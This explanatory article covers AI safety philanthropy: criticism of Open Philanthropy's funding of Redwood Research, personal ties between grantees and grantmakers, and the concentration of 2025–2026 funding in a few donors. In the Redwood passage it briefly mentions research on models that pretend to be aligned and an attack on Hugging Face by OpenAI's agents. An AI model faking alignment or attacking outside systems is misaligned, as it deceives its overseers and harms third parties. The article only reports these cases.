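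An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that Steinhardt had sent a list of academics in November and December 2022, when the grantmaker was working full-time on applications from people who had lost FTX funding. The grantmaker then prioritized larger grants and writing, but had not rejected anyone on the list and expected to agree with many of Steinhardt's suggestions. The reply supports Nanda's point about time, but also Steinhardt's complaint, since Open Philanthropy had found the time to give Redwood more than $20 million.

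### Redwood's ties to its funder

The critics suspected that personal ties had made Open Philanthropy too generous to Redwood. They wrote that two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with one of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers, and that a Redwood board member was married to another grantmaker there. Holden Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy while he sat on Redwood's board. Many Open Philanthropy staff also worked from Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

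These ties could also make Redwood's work harder for others to judge. Open Philanthropy already knew Redwood's plans and unpublished results, so Redwood did not need to publish to keep its main source of money. Outsiders then had little evidence to question the funder's opinion.

One commenter defended Karnofsky's seat on Redwood's board by noting that investors usually take seats on the boards of companies they fund, and that FTX's investors were criticized after its collapse for not doing so. A seat helps a funder notice trouble early. But Karnofsky also had a duty to Redwood, and a grantmaker who overrates a charity does not lose money as an investor would. Open Philanthropy kept funding Redwood, though his and Cotra's warnings to Thomas about growing too fast suggest that their closeness to the organization did not stop them from criticizing it.

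Another commenter asked who was in these relationships, whether the relationships overlapped with the grants, and whether the grantmakers involved could have influenced the decisions. The critics had given no names or dates. They showed that Open Philanthropy needed strict rules about who could take part in its decisions on Redwood, but they did not show that anyone had broken such rules.

The critics had a similar concern about the Constellation office. They said about ten people, five of them members, had described pressure to conform there, including a sense that they should agree with funders over lunch. One reader thought the original complaint was too vague to mean anything, since people feel some pressure in every workplace. A woman at ARC Evals wrote that she had never felt she had to defer to anyone at Constellation, and that the office had been very useful while her group was getting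 started. Constellation gave new groups desks and colleagues, but researchers who wanted grants worked next to the people who awarded them.

### Funding in 2026

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes that year, the most in its history, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The AI safety funding estimates below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide that Manifund, a small funder, updated in November.

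| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

Including the smaller funders that Manifund lists, the 2025 figures total about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave 72 percent. Its share for 2026 would be about 54 percent. The true share may be lower, because Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks, and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder of AI safety. In 2025 it gave at least ten times as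 much as SFF, but only about seven times as much as Longview.

The number of funders understates how much organizations depend on the same donors. Moskovitz became SFF's second donor in 2026 and is paying for $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main round. He also supports Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process. An organization with grants from Moskovitz, SFF and Lightcone Commons may therefore still rely heavily on his money.

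FAR AI is a partial exception, with commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fund supported by an association of AI companies, among others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents this variety as protection against changes in funding, but it does not give each funder's share, so outsiders cannot tell whether FAR AI could manage without the largest. FAR AI also makes grants to other researchers, for which it received $12 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2024. In 2026, it and the Center for AI Safety joined a panel that gives SFF non-binding opinions on disputed grants.

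Redwood's support has grown even more. It received $36.6 million in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million over the next two years. Redwood still depends mainly on the same funder, though its record is much stronger than in 2021 and now includes research on models that pretend to be aligned and a part in investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

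The shortage of people to judge grants has continued too. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. These sums suggest that a few people's opinions will matter at least as much as they did in 2021, though a recruiter has reason to make a job sound important.

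Much of the money also depends on the companies whose products the grantees examine. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, and planned to use any significant return for philanthropy. Coefficient now invests in some AI companies too, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity. These steps reduce the personal gain from AI stocks, but grantees could still lose funding if those stocks fell.

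In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted cited an estimate of 10 percent from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz, Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and donors who work at AI companies are all heavily exposed to such a fall. Another person suggested that funding might matter much less after a crash. A crash might slow AI and leave more time for safety research, but the organizations doing that research would still need money for salaries.
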